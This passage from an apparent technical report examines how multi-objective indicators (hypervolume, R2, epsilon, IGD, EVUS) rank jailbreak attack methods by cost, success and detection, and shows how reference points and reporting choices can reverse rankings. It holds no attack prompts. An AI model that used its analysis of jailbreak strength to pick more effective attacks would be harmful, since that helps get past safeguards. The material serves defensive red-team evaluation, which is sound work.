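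Hypervolume-based indicators are no longer the only strictly compliant ones. Guerreiro and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they were, and many papers give this as a reason for choosing hypervolume. *Reinvestigating the R2 Indicator Achieving Pareto Compliance by Integration* (Schäpermeier and Kerschke, 2024) showed that an exact version of an older indicator, R2, is also strictly compliant for two objectives. *Computing the Integral R2 Indicator by Perspective Mapping and Box Decomposition* (Emmerich, 2026) extended the exact calculation to three or more objectives.

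R2 measures losses from an ideal point, which for attacks would be 100% success at no cost. Each setting has two losses: its failure rate and its cost, here divided by $100. For each weight w between 0 and 1, R2 multiplies the cost loss by w and the failure loss by 1 − w, and keeps the larger result. A method's value at that weight is the lowest result among its settings. R2 is the average of these values over all weights, so lower is better. The older version used a finite list of weights and was only weakly compliant, because adding a setting that was best only between two listed weights could leave the score unchanged.

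At a weight of 0.5, Method A's loss is 0.35 and Method B's is 0.20, so B is better. But A has lower losses when the weights strongly favour either low cost or high success. R2, the average loss over all weights, is about 0.20 for A and 0.25 for B, so it ranks A above B, the reverse of the hypervolume ranking.

Magnitude is another strictly compliant indicator, from Emmerich (2026), in *The Magnitude of Dominated Sets*. For two objectives it is

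1 + (X + Y)/2 + H/4,

where H is the hypervolume and X and Y are the front's greatest distances from the corner along each axis. The extra terms give credit for extreme results, including some on the boundary that add no area.

| Indicator, with both axes scaled from 0 to 1 | Method A | Method B | Stronger attack method |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Hypervolume (higher is better) | 0.39 | 0.45 | B |
| Exact R2 (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.25 | A |
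| Magnitude (higher is better) | 2.00 | 1.79 | A |

Magnitude also depends on the units. In dollars and percentage points, Method B would lead by 1,181 to 1,066. All three indicators are strictly compliant, yet they disagree because Methods A and B are incomparable, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. A red team therefore can't cite strict compliance as evidence that B is the stronger attack. It would need to defend hypervolume's trade-off between cost and success, for example by arguing that the assumed budgets are realistic.

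### Why the middle of a front counts most

Li and colleagues warn that hypervolume favours knees, while IGD favours evenly spread points. A knee is a part of the front that bulges towards the ideal point, where moving in either direction gives up a lot on one objective for a small gain on the other. Favouring knees suits someone who wants a balanced compromise, but a defender may be more worried about the lowest-cost attack or the most successful one.

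The effect also occurs without a bulge. Suppose an attack method's success rate rises in a straight line with cost, from 0% at $0 to 100% at $100. A red team that reports only the setting at $50 and 50% gets a hypervolume of 2,500. A team that reports two settings, at $10 and 10% and at $90 and 90%, gets 1,700, because most of the assumed attackers have budgets between $10 and $90, and the only reported setting they can afford has a 10% success rate.

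Points in the middle of the front usually count more, partly because of the area each point adds between its neighbours. On a straight stretch of front with evenly spaced points, that area is the horizontal step between points times the vertical step. Steps of 5 by 5 and 7 by 1 cover the same distance along the front, but the first adds 25 and the second only 7. A point therefore adds most where the front slopes at about 45 degrees on the plot, and least where it is nearly flat or nearly vertical. On a front that bulges towards the ideal point, the 45-degree part is usually near the middle.

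Hypervolume is a popular indicator, but researchers have only partly worked out which sets of points maximise it. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, the exact best positions with two objectives are known only for straight fronts, where the points should be evenly spaced. *Hypervolume-Optimal μ-Distributions on Line/Plane-based Pareto Fronts in Three Dimensions* (2021) reports that the best set includes both ends of the front only if the corner is far enough away.

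For curved fronts, researchers mostly rely on numerical searches. In *Difficulties in Fair Performance Comparison of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms*, Ishibuchi, Pang and Shang (2022) searched for the nine points with the highest hypervolume on each of two curved fronts. On both, the points crowded towards the centre, and on the front that bulged towards the ideal point, they included neither end. The researchers also searched for sets of 45 points on fronts with three objectives. These sets looked uneven, and the researchers considered regular grids of 45 points intuitively better, but the grids had lower hypervolumes.

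Hypervolume may give little weight to a front's extremes, even when the front includes them. Raising Method A's expensive setting from 90% to 100% success would add only 200, because only attackers with at least $80 would benefit. Raising Method B's expensive setting from 70% to 80% would add 600. A defender protecting against a well-funded group might care far more about the first change. *Analyzing the Landscape of the Indicator-based Subset Selection Problem* (2025) notes that researchers use other indicators alongside hypervolume because it can favour unevenly spread points. For a red team, it may be enough to report the hypervolume alongside the lowest cost of a useful attack and the highest success rate, with the setting that produced each of those two.

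### Why reporting more settings raises the score

A method's hypervolume rises whenever it gains a setting inside the corner that none of its existing settings equals or dominates. A red team can therefore make a method look stronger by testing it at more settings. Suppose the team tries Method A at a third setting, where it succeeds on 60% of requests for $50. Method A's hypervolume rises from 3,900 to 4,800, overtaking Method B's 4,450. Yet Method B's expensive setting dominates the new one, with 70% success for $40, so an attacker with access to both methods would never use Method A's new setting.

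The increase is correct, because the new setting helps an attacker who has only Method A and between $50 and $80 to spend. But the comparison is unfair if Method B also has useful settings that nobody tried.

The straight-line attack method shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a red team reports n settings and spaces them as well as possible. The hypervolume, as a share of the whole area, is

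n / (2(n + 1)).

| Settings reported | Average success for a random budget |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 25.0% |
| 2 | 33.3% |
| 3 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 41.7% |
| 10 | 45.5% |
| 36 | 48.6% |
| Every possible setting | 50.0% |

The attack is the same in every row, but one setting gives half of the full score and ten give about 91%, so adding a setting matters most when there are few. Guerreiro and colleagues call this pattern of diminishing returns submodularity, meaning that a given point never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set within it.

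*Multi-Objective Generative Optimization via Expected Hypervolume Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the effect of random sampling in terms of coverage, where a result covers a target if it is at least as good on every objective. If one setting in ten would cover a target, 36 independent random choices have about a 98% chance of including at least one that does.

### Would equal-sized subsets make comparisons fair?

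Ishibuchi and colleagues propose selecting the same number of points from each set before comparing hypervolumes. In one of their experiments, an optimisation algorithm scored highest with a population of 5,985 solutions, while some competing runs kept only 210. The researchers then picked 210 solutions from each final population, one at a time, always adding the one that raised hypervolume most. The algorithm still came first, so its lead wasn't due only to having more points. Guerreiro and colleagues note that this greedy selection always reaches at least 63% of the best possible hypervolume for a subset of that size.

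In the invented example, the remedy would select two of Method A's three settings. The best pair is $10 and $50, with a hypervolume of 4,200, so Method B leads again. But this drops the 90% setting, Method A's most successful attack. Real attackers can use any setting they find, so a defender shouldn't ignore that one to make two reports the same length.

Choosing equal-sized subsets also doesn't correct for one team having tried more settings than another. With the straight-line method, two settings picked at random would score 25% on average, while the best possible pair would score 33.3%. A team that tried 36 settings could choose a pair close to the best, but a team that tried only two would have to use those two. Ishibuchi and colleagues cite evidence that subset size has little effect on comparisons, but those subsets ranged from 15 solutions to more than 5,000. Many red teams report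 fewer than 15 settings, and with so few, each extra one can make a large difference.

Giving each method an equal search budget suits red-teaming better than comparing equal-sized subsets of results. Tang and colleagues gave each optimisation algorithm the same number of evaluations, first 100,000 and then 10 million, and compared all the non-dominated solutions each had found. A red team could similarly give each attack method the same budget for finding and testing settings, then keep every non-dominated result. Equal-sized subsets would still help in choosing a shortlist of attacks to rerun on each new version of a system.

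Methods given equal search can still end up with different numbers of points. With He and colleagues' curves of success against calls, a single run of best-of-N sampling can yield up to 100 points, one for each possible limit on calls. A fixed template that makes one call yields only one. If that is all the template can do, its lower hypervolume reflects a real lack of options for attackers who can make more calls.

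## How does the choice of reference point change the ranking?

The hypervolumes of Methods A and B depend on a cost limit as well as on the four results. Changing the limit changes which method scores higher, even with the same results.

| Cost limit | Method A | Method B | Higher score |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| $50 | 1,200 | 950 | A |
| $100 | 3,900 | 4,450 | B |
| $400 | 30,900 | 25,450 | A |

Scores in different rows aren't comparable, because a higher limit adds area to both methods' scores. Converted to average success rates for a random budget, the scores put Method A ahead by 24% to 19% with a $50 limit and by 77% to 64% with a $400 limit.

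### Where the lead changes

Raising the cost limit by one dollar adds a strip to each method's area, one dollar wide and as tall as the method's best success rate at that budget. Between $10 and $35, an attacker can afford only Method A, which builds a lead of 25 × 30 = 750. From $35 to $40, Method B's 50% beats A's 30%, so the lead shrinks by 100 to 650. Above $40, B gains 40 on A per dollar, so it makes up the remaining 650 in another $16.25, and the two methods tie at a limit of $56.25.

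By $80, Method B has built up a lead of 950. A's expensive setting then becomes affordable, and A gains 20 per dollar, which takes $47.50 to make up the 950. The second tie is at $127.50. The same answers come from writing each hypervolume as a function of the limit C:

- Method A: 30(C − 10) for C from $10 to $80, and 90C − 5,100 above $80
- Method B: 70C − 2,550 for C of $40 or more

For an attacker with a known budget, the better method changes at $35 and $80. The hypervolume ranking changes later, at $56.25 and $127.50, because the score also covers attackers with smaller budgets. At a $50 limit, Method A has the higher hypervolume because the assumed attackers include people with $10 to $35, who can't afford Method B. An attacker with exactly $50 would do better with Method B, so the ranking at that limit doesn't describe them. To find out what that attacker can do, a red team only needs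 the best success rate at $50.

The choice of limit can't reverse the ranking if one method does at least as well as the other at every budget, because its hypervolume lead never shrinks as the limit rises. If the better method changes only once as the budget grows, the hypervolume ranking can change at most once.

A low limit excludes expensive attacks. At $50, Method A's $80 setting adds nothing to its score, even if that setting succeeds on every request. A high limit favours the method with the highest success rate, because budgets large enough for any setting make up more of the average. As the limit grows, Method A's average approaches 90% and Method B's approaches 70%, their highest success rates. Even a small difference between these rates decides the ranking once the limit is high enough. If A's $80 setting succeeded on only 71% of requests, A would still overtake B at limits above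 $1,030. A very high limit therefore gives nearly the same ranking as comparing each method's highest success rate and ignoring cost.

### Objectives with a natural limit

The worst possible success rate for an attack is 0% and the worst possible detection rate is 100%, so those are the obvious coordinates for the reference point on those two axes. Cost has no worst possible value, since an attacker can always spend more.

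Natural limits can rule out some ranking reversals. In the three-objective version of the example, Method A led with the reference point at $100 and 100% detection. If only the detection limit moved, B would overtake A at about 225%, but detection can't exceed 100%. With the detection limit at 100%, A also leads at every cost limit. The ranking could still reverse if the methods had other detection rates, but a red team would only need to vary the cost limit to check.

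The natural limit of 0% success isn't always the right reference point, because it gives an attack credit for harmful responses that the attacker could have got by sending the requests unaltered. Suppose unaltered requests already succeed 20% of the time at almost no cost. If the red team counts only success above 20%, the scores at a $50 limit fall to 400 for Method A and 650 for Method B, so B ranks first. The two would tie if the red team counted only success above 10%. Li and colleagues similarly recommend that software engineers remove results nobody would want, such as a set of tests that costs nothing and covers no code, before computing any indicator.

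### Two published reversals

Li and colleagues constructed two sets of results, with lower values better on both objectives. One set contains only the extremes, (0, 5) and (5, 0). The other contains four points between them: (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1). With the reference point at (6, 6), the inner points have the larger hypervolume, 19 compared with 11. With the reference point at (11, 11), the ranking reverses, and the extremes have a hypervolume of 96 compared with 94 for the inner points.

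All six points lie on one straight line and none dominates another, so the sets differ only in which part of the line they cover. With the reference point at (r, r), the extremes score r² − 25 and the inner points score r² − 2r − 5, so the sets tie at r = 10 and the extremes win only above that. Li and colleagues suggest that someone who prefers extreme results could deliberately place the reference point well beyond the front, for example by adding the front's full range to its worst values. In their own example, this puts the reference point at (10, 10), where both sets score 75, so the suggested distance isn't quite enough to express the preference.

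A small change in the reference point can reverse the ranking. Li and Yao (2017), in *Dominance Move*, give a pair of sets that score 44 and 40 with the reference point at (11, 9), but 48 and 49 when it moves inwards on one objective and outwards on the other, to (10, 11). They propose avoiding the reference point by measuring the smallest total distance that one set's points must move to equal or dominate every point in the other. But that total adds up movements on different objectives, so a red team would still have to make a value judgement about how many dollars count the same as one percentage point of attack success.

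These reversals are consistent with a theoretical result that Ishibuchi and colleagues describe in their 2022 paper on fair comparison. They write that the reference point has little effect for a straight front with two objectives, because the best possible set (evenly spaced, with both ends) stays the same once the reference point is far enough away. That result applies only to the best possible set, while a red team has to compare the sets it actually found. In Li and colleagues' example, the six points together are the best possible six for both reference points, yet the ranking of the two extremes against the four inner points reverses.

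### Why the front's shape matters

With three objectives, even the best possible set can depend heavily on the reference point. Ishibuchi, Imada and colleagues (2018) tested this on artificial fronts in *How to Specify a Reference Point in Hypervolume Calculation*. They rescaled each objective to run from 0 (best) to 1 (worst) along the front, which put the nadir, the point with the worst value on every objective, at 1.0 on each axis. They tried five reference points, at 1.0, 1.1, 1.5, 2.0 and 10 on every axis.

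In one experiment, a search algorithm ran five times for each of five reference points, looking for the set of 50 points with the highest hypervolume. All 25 resulting sets were then scored at every reference point to find the best set for each. On a flat triangular front, the same set won at all four reference points from 1.1 to 10. On an inverted triangle, the winning set changed each time the reference point moved. Its 50 points were all inside the triangle when the reference point was at the nadir, but all but one were on the edges when it was at 10.

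Moving the reference point outwards along one objective adds a slab of volume, and each result's share of that slab depends only on the other objectives. On the upright triangle, one point is worst on the first objective but best on both others. That point dominates all the others when the first objective is ignored, so it alone gains volume. The inverted triangle has an edge of points that are equally bad on the first objective but trade off the other two, so every point on that edge gains volume.

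When the cost limit is raised, the extra credit a setting gains depends only on its success and detection. If the most expensive setting is also the most successful and the least detected, it is the only one that gains. If the expensive settings trade success against detection, several gain. When success and cost are the only objectives, only the most successful setting gains, which is why Method A's $80 setting eventually puts A ahead in the example as the limit rises.

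Ishibuchi, Imada and colleagues also constructed seven sets of 91 points, ranging from sets crowded in the centre of the front to sets crowded along its edges. On the upright triangle, the evenly spread set ranked first at every reference point they tried. On the inverted triangle, four different sets ranked first as the reference point moved from just beyond the nadir to 2.0, and the evenly spread set did so only at 1.06, 1.08 and 1.10. These sets were constructed, but the paper cites earlier experiments by the same group in which the reference point also affected comparisons of real algorithms.

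The corner can affect which results a search finds as well as how they score. When Ishibuchi and colleagues ran the search on harder versions of both triangles with the corner at 1.01, it always converged on a small region of the front. A red team that uses software to search for the settings with the highest hypervolume could have the same problem. If the limit is barely above the cost of the most expensive useful attack, finding that attack adds almost nothing to the hypervolume.

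### The rules researchers use

The usual advice in optimisation research is to put the reference point slightly beyond the nadir, but researchers don't agree on how far. Ishibuchi and colleagues found studies of the same test problem that put it 1%, 10%, 40% and 100% beyond, and one that put it exactly at the nadir.

One proposed rule is based on how much each point adds to the score. If five points are evenly spaced on a straight front from (0, 1) to (1, 0), each inner point adds a square with sides of 1/4, or an area of 0.0625. With the reference point at (r, r), each end point adds a rectangle of 1/4 by r − 1. The end points add nothing at r = 1, 0.025 each at r = 1.1 and 0.125 each at r = 1.5, which is twice as much as an inner point. All five points add the same amount only at r = 1.25.

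The general rule is r = 1 + 1/H, where H is the number of equal gaps between neighbouring points along one edge of the front. For two objectives, H is one less than the number of points. For m objectives and n points, H is the largest whole number for which a regular grid with H gaps along each edge has at most n points. Such a grid has (H + m − 1)! / (H! (m − 1)!) points. With 50 points, r is 1.125 for three objectives and 1.333 for five, so the reference point is further out when points are sparser.

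We can apply these distances to Methods A and B, whose costs run from $10 to $80, a range of $70. In the table, the success floor stays at 0% and the cost limit is $80 plus a fraction of that range.

| Distance beyond the nadir | Cost limit | Method A | Method B | Higher score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0% | $80 | 2,100 | 3,050 | B |
| 10% | $87 | 2,730 | 3,540 | B |
| 40% | $108 | 4,620 | 5,010 | B |
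| 100% | $150 | 8,400 | 7,950 | A |

Published practice therefore supports either ranking, and the proposed rule doesn't settle the matter. Each method has two settings, so H is 1 and the cost limit is $150, which puts Method A ahead. If a team instead counted all four pooled settings, H would be 3 and the limit about $103, which would put Method B ahead. The first reading is closer to the paper, which assumes that the sets being compared are the same size. But applying it to success as well would put the reference point at a success rate of −30%, which is impossible. The rule comes from abstract test problems and doesn't account for objectives with natural limits.

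Ishibuchi and colleagues also warn that their rule may not suit curved fronts. On a curved version of the inverted triangle, a set crowded towards the centre scored higher than an evenly spread set when they used the recommended corner. The evenly spread set scored higher only with the corner at 1.6 or beyond. Researchers are still studying the question even for two objectives. *Reference Point Specification in Greedy Inclusion Hypervolume-based Subset Selection* (2025) tests a range of corners on straight, curved and disconnected fronts to find those that lead to evenly spread selections.

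### EVUS and its sample cap

A score can depend on a reference point even when its definition doesn't use that term. One example is EVUS, a measure of jailbreak strength that Limbach and colleagues describe in an appendix to their paper on Indirect Harmfulness Optimization. It averages the expected success rate over every number of samples up to a cap N and every severity threshold from 0 to 1.

They argue that EVUS avoids several weaknesses of attack success rate. Suppose one attack draws four responses that each score 0.49 for harmfulness, and another draws one that scores 0.51 and three that score 0. With a cut-off of 0.5, the success rates are 0% and 100%. The EVUS values are 0.49 and about 0.32, so the consistent attack ranks higher.

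EVUS is in effect a hypervolume with three objectives: success, severity and number of samples. Success and severity have natural floors at zero, but the number of samples has no natural limit, so N does the same job as the cost limit in the example of Methods A and B. Suppose each sample has a chance p of producing a response with severity c and otherwise produces a harmless one. The chance of at least one harmful response in n samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Only thresholds up to c count it as a success, which multiplies the score by c. Averaging over n from 1 to N gives the paper's formula:

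EVUS(N) = c × [1 − (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ) / (Np)].

The table compares a rare but severe attack (c = 0.75, p = 0.001) with a frequent but mild one (c = 0.25, p = 0.1).

| Sample cap N | Rare and severe | Frequent and mild | Higher score |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 16 | 0.006 | 0.135 | Frequent and mild |
| 128 | 0.046 | 0.232 | Frequent and mild |
| 1,024 | 0.281 | 0.248 | Rare and severe |

The top-ranked attack changes at a cap of about 860 samples. With a cap of one sample, EVUS is c × p, the average severity of a response. As the cap grows, EVUS approaches c, so the more severe attack eventually ranks first, however rarely it works. A cap of 1,024 makes sense for an attacker who can send a thousand attempts per request, but 16 would be more realistic on a service that suspends accounts after a few dozen attempts.

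The October 2026 version of the paper uses EVUS only to develop the attack, for example to choose the prompt length and training settings. It mostly sets the cap at 128, but uses 64 in one set of tests. Its main results are attack success rates with 512 samples and a severity cut-off of 0.8, even though the appendix calls attack success rate an "unreliable basis for comparing attack methods". Attack success rate is easier to explain than EVUS, but it also depends on a chosen number of samples, and it brings back the cut-off that EVUS was meant to avoid. Both attacks in the table would score zero on it, because neither produces a response with a severity of 0.8.

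### Data, convention or threat model?

A red team can take the cost limit from its data, from a convention or from a threat model, which describes the attackers the defender expects and what they can spend.

Teams that take the limit from the data usually use the worst value in any run, as did several of the software engineering studies reviewed by Li and colleagues. This requires no judgement about attackers, but it makes the score depend on which attacks the team happened to try. In the example, the limit would be $80, and Method A's most successful setting would add nothing to its score because it would lie exactly on the limit. If the team also tried an unrelated attack that cost $400, the limit would rise to $400 and A would overtake B.

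A convention such as 10% beyond the nadir makes it harder to pick a limit that favours one method, and it lets other people reproduce the calculation. But the 10% is a share of a range that comes from the data, so the limit still changes when the results do. The conventions also serve a different purpose from a defender's. Ishibuchi and colleagues wanted evenly spread points to count equally, which is sensible for judging whether an algorithm has covered a front, but a defender has no particular reason to want a $10 attack and an $80 attack to count equally.

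A limit based on a threat model makes a claim about attackers that other people can dispute. If the defender believes that attackers' budgets are spread evenly up to $100 per request, then $100 is the right limit and hypervolume measures their average success. If that belief is wrong, someone with better evidence can correct it and recompute the score. Li and colleagues also advise choosing the reference point to match the decision maker's preferences when these are known. The defender should write down the limit before seeing the results, because anyone who knows which limits change the ranking can choose one that produces the ranking they want.

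A limit based on a threat model can still exclude an important attack. With a $60 limit, for instance, Method A's 90% success rate at $80 would not count towards the score. The red team should list excluded attacks separately, since prices can fall and the estimate of attackers' budgets may be too low.

The defender can often give only a range for the limit, and the crossovers show whether that range is precise enough to settle the ranking. If the highest plausible budget is between $60 and $120, Method B leads throughout. If it is between $100 and $200, either method could lead, and the red team should report the crossover at $127.50 instead of naming a winner.

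## What does the epsilon indicator reward?

The epsilon indicator measures how much one front must improve to match or beat every point of another. It compares the two fronts directly, so it needs no reference point. The additive form subtracts the same amount from every objective, while the multiplicative form divides every objective by the same factor. A lower score is better in both.

Zitzler and colleagues set out both forms of the indicator in a technical report in June 2002, then published it in their 2003 paper on the limits of scoring fronts separately. They based it on a kind of guarantee used in theoretical computer science, for example that an algorithm's answer is always within a factor of two of the best possible one. The multiplicative form is less common, according to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021). That guide writes the factor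 as 1 + ε, so a factor of 2 corresponds to an ε of 1.

Both forms are simplest when lower values are better on every objective, so we replace success with the failure rate, which is 100% minus the success rate. Let c(a) be the cost of setting a and f(a) its failure rate in percentage points. The two forms are then:

- Additive: ε₊(A, B) = max over b in B, min over a in A, of max{c(a) − c(b), f(a) − f(b)}
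- Multiplicative: ε×(A, B) = max over b in B, min over a in A, of max{c(a) / c(b), f(a) / f(b)}

In the formulas, the inner maximum finds the objective on which setting a falls furthest short of setting b. The minimum then picks the setting in A with the smallest such shortfall, and the outer maximum takes the shortfall for the setting in B that A matches least closely.

### Two forms, two winners

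The additive form needs an exchange rate between dollars and percentage points, and we count $1 as one point. A different rate would change the scores, whereas the multiplicative form gives the same scores in any currency. Method B reaches 70% success for $40. Method A's cheap setting succeeds 40 points less often, and its expensive setting costs $40 more, so the gap is 40 either way. The table gives the gap for each of the four results.

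| Result to match | Method that has to match it | Additive gap | Multiplicative gap |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| B's 50% for $35 | A | 20 | 1.4 |
| B's 70% for $40 | A | 40 | 2 |
| A's 30% for $10 | B | 25 | 3.5 |
| A's 90% for $80 | B | 20 | 3 |

Each method's score is its larger gap. In the additive form, A needs an improvement of 40 to cover B, and B needs only 25 to cover A, so B looks better. In the multiplicative form, A needs a factor of 2 and B a factor of 3.5, so A looks better.

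Cost determines all four scores. Method B's worst gap, between $35 and $10, is smaller in dollars than Method A's, between $80 and $40, but larger as a ratio. According to the documentation for moocore, a software library for computing quality indicators, taking logarithms of all the values, computing the additive form and undoing the logarithm gives exactly the multiplicative form. On a logarithmic scale, a dollar counts eight times as much near $10 as near $80. The multiplicative form therefore favours methods with very cheap settings and, because it also uses ratios of failure rates, methods that hardly ever fail. Method A has both the cheapest setting and the most successful one.

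### Reading the two scores together

Neither score means much without the other. In the additive form, the pair of scores has four possible readings:

| Improvement A needs | Improvement B needs | Relation between the fronts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Above 0 | For every B setting, A has one that is better on every objective |
| 0 or below | Above 0 | A's front is better |
| 0 | 0 | The fronts are identical |
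| Above 0 | Above 0 | Neither front dominates |

The multiplicative form works the same way with 1 in place of 0. Methods A and B fall in the last row under both forms, which confirms that they are incomparable.

If Method A gained a setting with 70% success for $35, the improvement it needs would drop from 40 to 0, while B's would stay at 25. The two scores together show that A's front is then better. B's 25 alone wouldn't be enough, because B also scored 25 when the fronts were incomparable. A score below 0, or a factor below 1, measures how much the rival's results could improve and still be matched. In an example by Zitzler and colleagues, one front scores 0.9 against another, so it would still match every rival result if the rival improved each of its values by 10%.

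Comparing in both directions produces a lot of numbers. With t methods there are t(t − 1) scores, so the 11 attack methods that He and colleagues tested would need 110. The comparisons may not add up to a ranking either. Take three attacks, each with a single setting, and count a dollar and a percentage point equally:

| Attack | Cost | Success | Detection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| X | $40 | 60% | 40% |
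| Y | $70 | 70% | 20% |
| Z | $50 | 40% | 10% |

X must improve by 20 to match Y, and Y must improve by 30 to match X, so X beats Y. Y beats Z and Z beats X by the same scores.

Scoring every method against one fixed reference set gives each a single number and removes such cycles. But two methods can then get the same score even when one dominates the other. For example, if the reference set is the point (1, 1) and lower values are better, (4, 2) and (4, 3) both need a factor of 4, even though the first dominates the second. Zitzler and colleagues used these points to show the same flaw in two other indicators.

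### The worst-covered result sets the score

A front scores well on the epsilon indicator if it has no large gaps. Hypervolume instead gives most weight to the middle. For the attack whose success rises in a straight line from 0% at $0 to 100% at $100, hypervolume ranked a single setting at $50 above a pair at $10 and $90. Measured against the whole line, the single setting has an additive epsilon score of 50, because it costs $50 more than the cheapest attack and its success rate is 50 points below the highest. The pair's largest gap is in the middle and gives it a score of 40. A lower score is better, so the epsilon indicator ranks the pair first.

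With n settings in the best positions on this line, the largest gap is 100/(2n), which is 50 for one setting, 25 for two (at $25 and $75) and 5 for ten. Testing more settings therefore helps here too, but only if the new settings fill the largest gap.

An improvement anywhere else, however large, leaves the score unchanged. Suppose Method B's $40 setting succeeded on 90% of requests instead of 70%. It would match A's best success rate at half the price, and B's hypervolume with a $100 limit would rise from 4,450 to 5,650. Yet all four epsilon scores would stay the same, because matching B with Method A would still cost up to $40 more, or up to twice as much, and Method B would still have no setting near $10. The multiplicative form would still rank A first, although anyone with access to both methods would no longer have a reason to use A's $80 setting.

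Li and Yao give an example in which the epsilon indicator can't separate two fronts. One front has more points and covers the range of trade-offs better, but each front needs an additive improvement of exactly 1 to cover the other. Hypervolume does separate them, at 52 to 47. So does Li and Yao's own measure of total movement, by which the better-spread front needs to move 1 and the other 4. In a second pair, one front dominates two of the other's points, but both have an epsilon score of 2.

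The indicator also uses only one objective when it compares two points. Li and Yao describe two results measured on ten objectives, where the first is better by 1 on nine of them and the second is better by 1 on the tenth, and both score 1. A red team that measures only success, cost and detection loses less information this way, but an attack that is slightly worse on one objective can still tie with one that is slightly worse on two.

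Li and colleagues conclude that the epsilon indicator is easy to use but less sensitive than hypervolume to differences in quality. They also cite experiments in which the two indicators gave very similar rankings, so ties and reversals like these may be uncommon among the large sets of results that optimisation algorithms produce. A red team that tests only two or three settings per method is more likely to see them, because a single gap is a large part of what it measured.

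Reporting the gap at every point would recover much of the lost information. *MOON-RL* (2026), which presents an optimisation method based on reinforcement learning, plots a separate additive value for each point on its front. It reverses the sign, so a positive value means that the point beats at least one baseline result on every objective. A negative value means only that each baseline result beats the point on at least one objective. The paper describes points with negative values as dominated by their closest baseline result, which is too strong, because Method A's cheap setting would get −20 against Method B even though nothing in B dominates it.

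### "Matches every rival result at twice the cost"

Zitzler and colleagues recommend the epsilon indicator for general comparisons, partly because it is quick to compute and partly because a factor has a clearer meaning than a hypervolume. Security readers have good reason to agree, because a defender can use the statement "Method A matches every result of Method B at twice the cost", whereas hypervolumes of 3,900 and 4,450 need a long explanation.

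The sentence is slightly inaccurate because the factor of 2 applies to every objective. It means that for each B setting, A has one with at most twice the cost and at most twice the failure rate. The second condition can be very weak. Method B's cheap setting fails on 50% of requests, and twice that is 100%, so even an attack that never worked would satisfy it. Method A meets both conditions with its $10 setting, which succeeds on only 30% of requests. To reach 50% success, an attacker using Method A would have to pay $80, about 2.3 times B's price.

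A red team that wants to report only cost should hold success fixed and compute the price ratio. In the example, Method A matches or beats every success rate of Method B for at most 2.3 times the price, but Method B can't reach A's 90% success rate at any tested price. These two facts are as easy to understand as the epsilon score and don't depend on how the indicator treats failure.

The other danger is that a single noisy or irrelevant result can determine the score. Suppose the red team finds a $1 setting for Method B that succeeds on one request in a hundred. No other setting is as cheap, so it belongs on B's front. Method A's lowest price is $10, so the factor A needs rises from 2 to 10. The new setting's 99% failure rate is only 1.4 times the 70% rate of A's cheap setting, so it counts as a good match for that setting, and the factor B needs falls from 3.5 to 3. Method B now ranks first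 because of an attack that almost never works, and the one success might be a judge's mistake. The same setting would add only 34 to B's hypervolume of 4,450.

The additive scores don't change in this case, but each of them also depends on a single result. A red team can reduce the danger by deciding before the test how successful an attack must be to count. It should also name the pair of settings behind each score, so readers can judge whether that pair matters.

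### Success rate or failure rate?

The additive form gives the same score whether results are reported as success rates or failure rates, since going from 70% to 90% success is the same 20-point change as going from 30% to 10% failure. The ratios are very different, though, because the failure rate falls by a factor of 3 while the success rate rises by a factor of only about 1.3.

In the original example, the multiplicative scores stay at 2 and 3.5 either way, because cost determines both. But if Method A's cheap setting cost $20 instead of $10, the choice would reverse the ranking.

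| Rate used with cost | Factor A needs | Factor B needs | Better score |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Failure rate | 2 | 3 | A |
| Success rate | 2 | 1.75 | B |

If we measure failure rates, Method B's worst relative gap is its 30% failure rate against A's 10%. Switching to success rates shrinks that gap to 70% against 90%, so B's worst gap becomes its $35 price against A's $20.

Success rates are usually the better choice for a defender. Raising an attack's success rate from 1% to 2% doubles the number of harmful responses, but it barely changes the failure rate, which falls from 99% to 98%. Failure rates make more sense when reliability matters most, as it does for an attacker who gets one chance. A team can make this choice without noticing, because software such as Debian's *eps_ind.c* accepts both objectives to maximise and objectives to minimise, and entering success as an objective to maximise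 gives the success-rate version.

With either rate, the multiplicative form requires every value to be greater than zero, according to the documentation for moocore's *epsilon_mult*. An attack that succeeds on every request has a failure rate of zero, and no finite factor can reduce another attack's 1% failure rate to zero. An unaltered request that costs nothing to prepare causes the same problem on the cost axis. The additive form accepts zeros, so a team with results like these can use it or give every attack a realistic minimum cost.

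## What does inverted generational distance reward?

The epsilon indicator depends only on the result that a method covers worst. Inverted generational distance (IGD) instead averages the distance d(r, s) from each point r of a reference set R, which stands in for the best possible front, to the nearest setting s in the method's front S:

IGD(S, R) = (1/|R|) × Σ over r in R of [min over s in S of d(r, s)]

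Lower scores are better, and d is usually straight-line distance. A front scores well if it lies close to the reference set and leaves no long stretch of that set uncovered. As before, we use failure rates and treat $1 as equal to one percentage point.

For the attack whose success rises in a straight line from 0% at $0 to 100% at $100, the reference set is the whole line. A single setting at $50 has an IGD of 35.4, and a pair at $10 and $90 has an IGD of 24.0. Lower is better, so IGD ranks the pair above the single setting, as the epsilon indicator did and hypervolume did not. The best possible pair, at $25 and $75, scores 17.7.

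*Difficulties in Specifying Reference Points to Calculate the Inverted Generational Distance* (Ishibuchi, Masuda and colleagues, 2014) traces the measure to 1998 and its name to 2004. Researchers adopted it for problems with many objectives because hypervolume takes too long to compute for them. A red team with two or three objectives gains little from the extra speed.

### Pooling the results of the methods

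Nobody knows the best possible attacks on a real system, so researchers usually build the reference set by pooling the results of all the methods compared and keeping those that no other result dominates. Li and colleagues describe this as common practice in software engineering, and two recent optimisation papers, *HEMO* (2026) and *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025), do the same.

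In the invented example, no result dominates another, so all four go into the reference set.

| Reference point | Distance from A | Distance from B |
|---|---:|---:|
| A's 30% for $10 | 0 | 32.0 |
| B's 50% for $35 | 32.0 | 0 |
| B's 70% for $40 | 44.7 | 0 |
| A's 90% for $80 | 0 | 44.7 |
| Average (IGD) | 19.2 | 19.2 |

The methods tie because the cheap settings are each other's nearest neighbours, as are the expensive ones, so the same two distances count against both methods.

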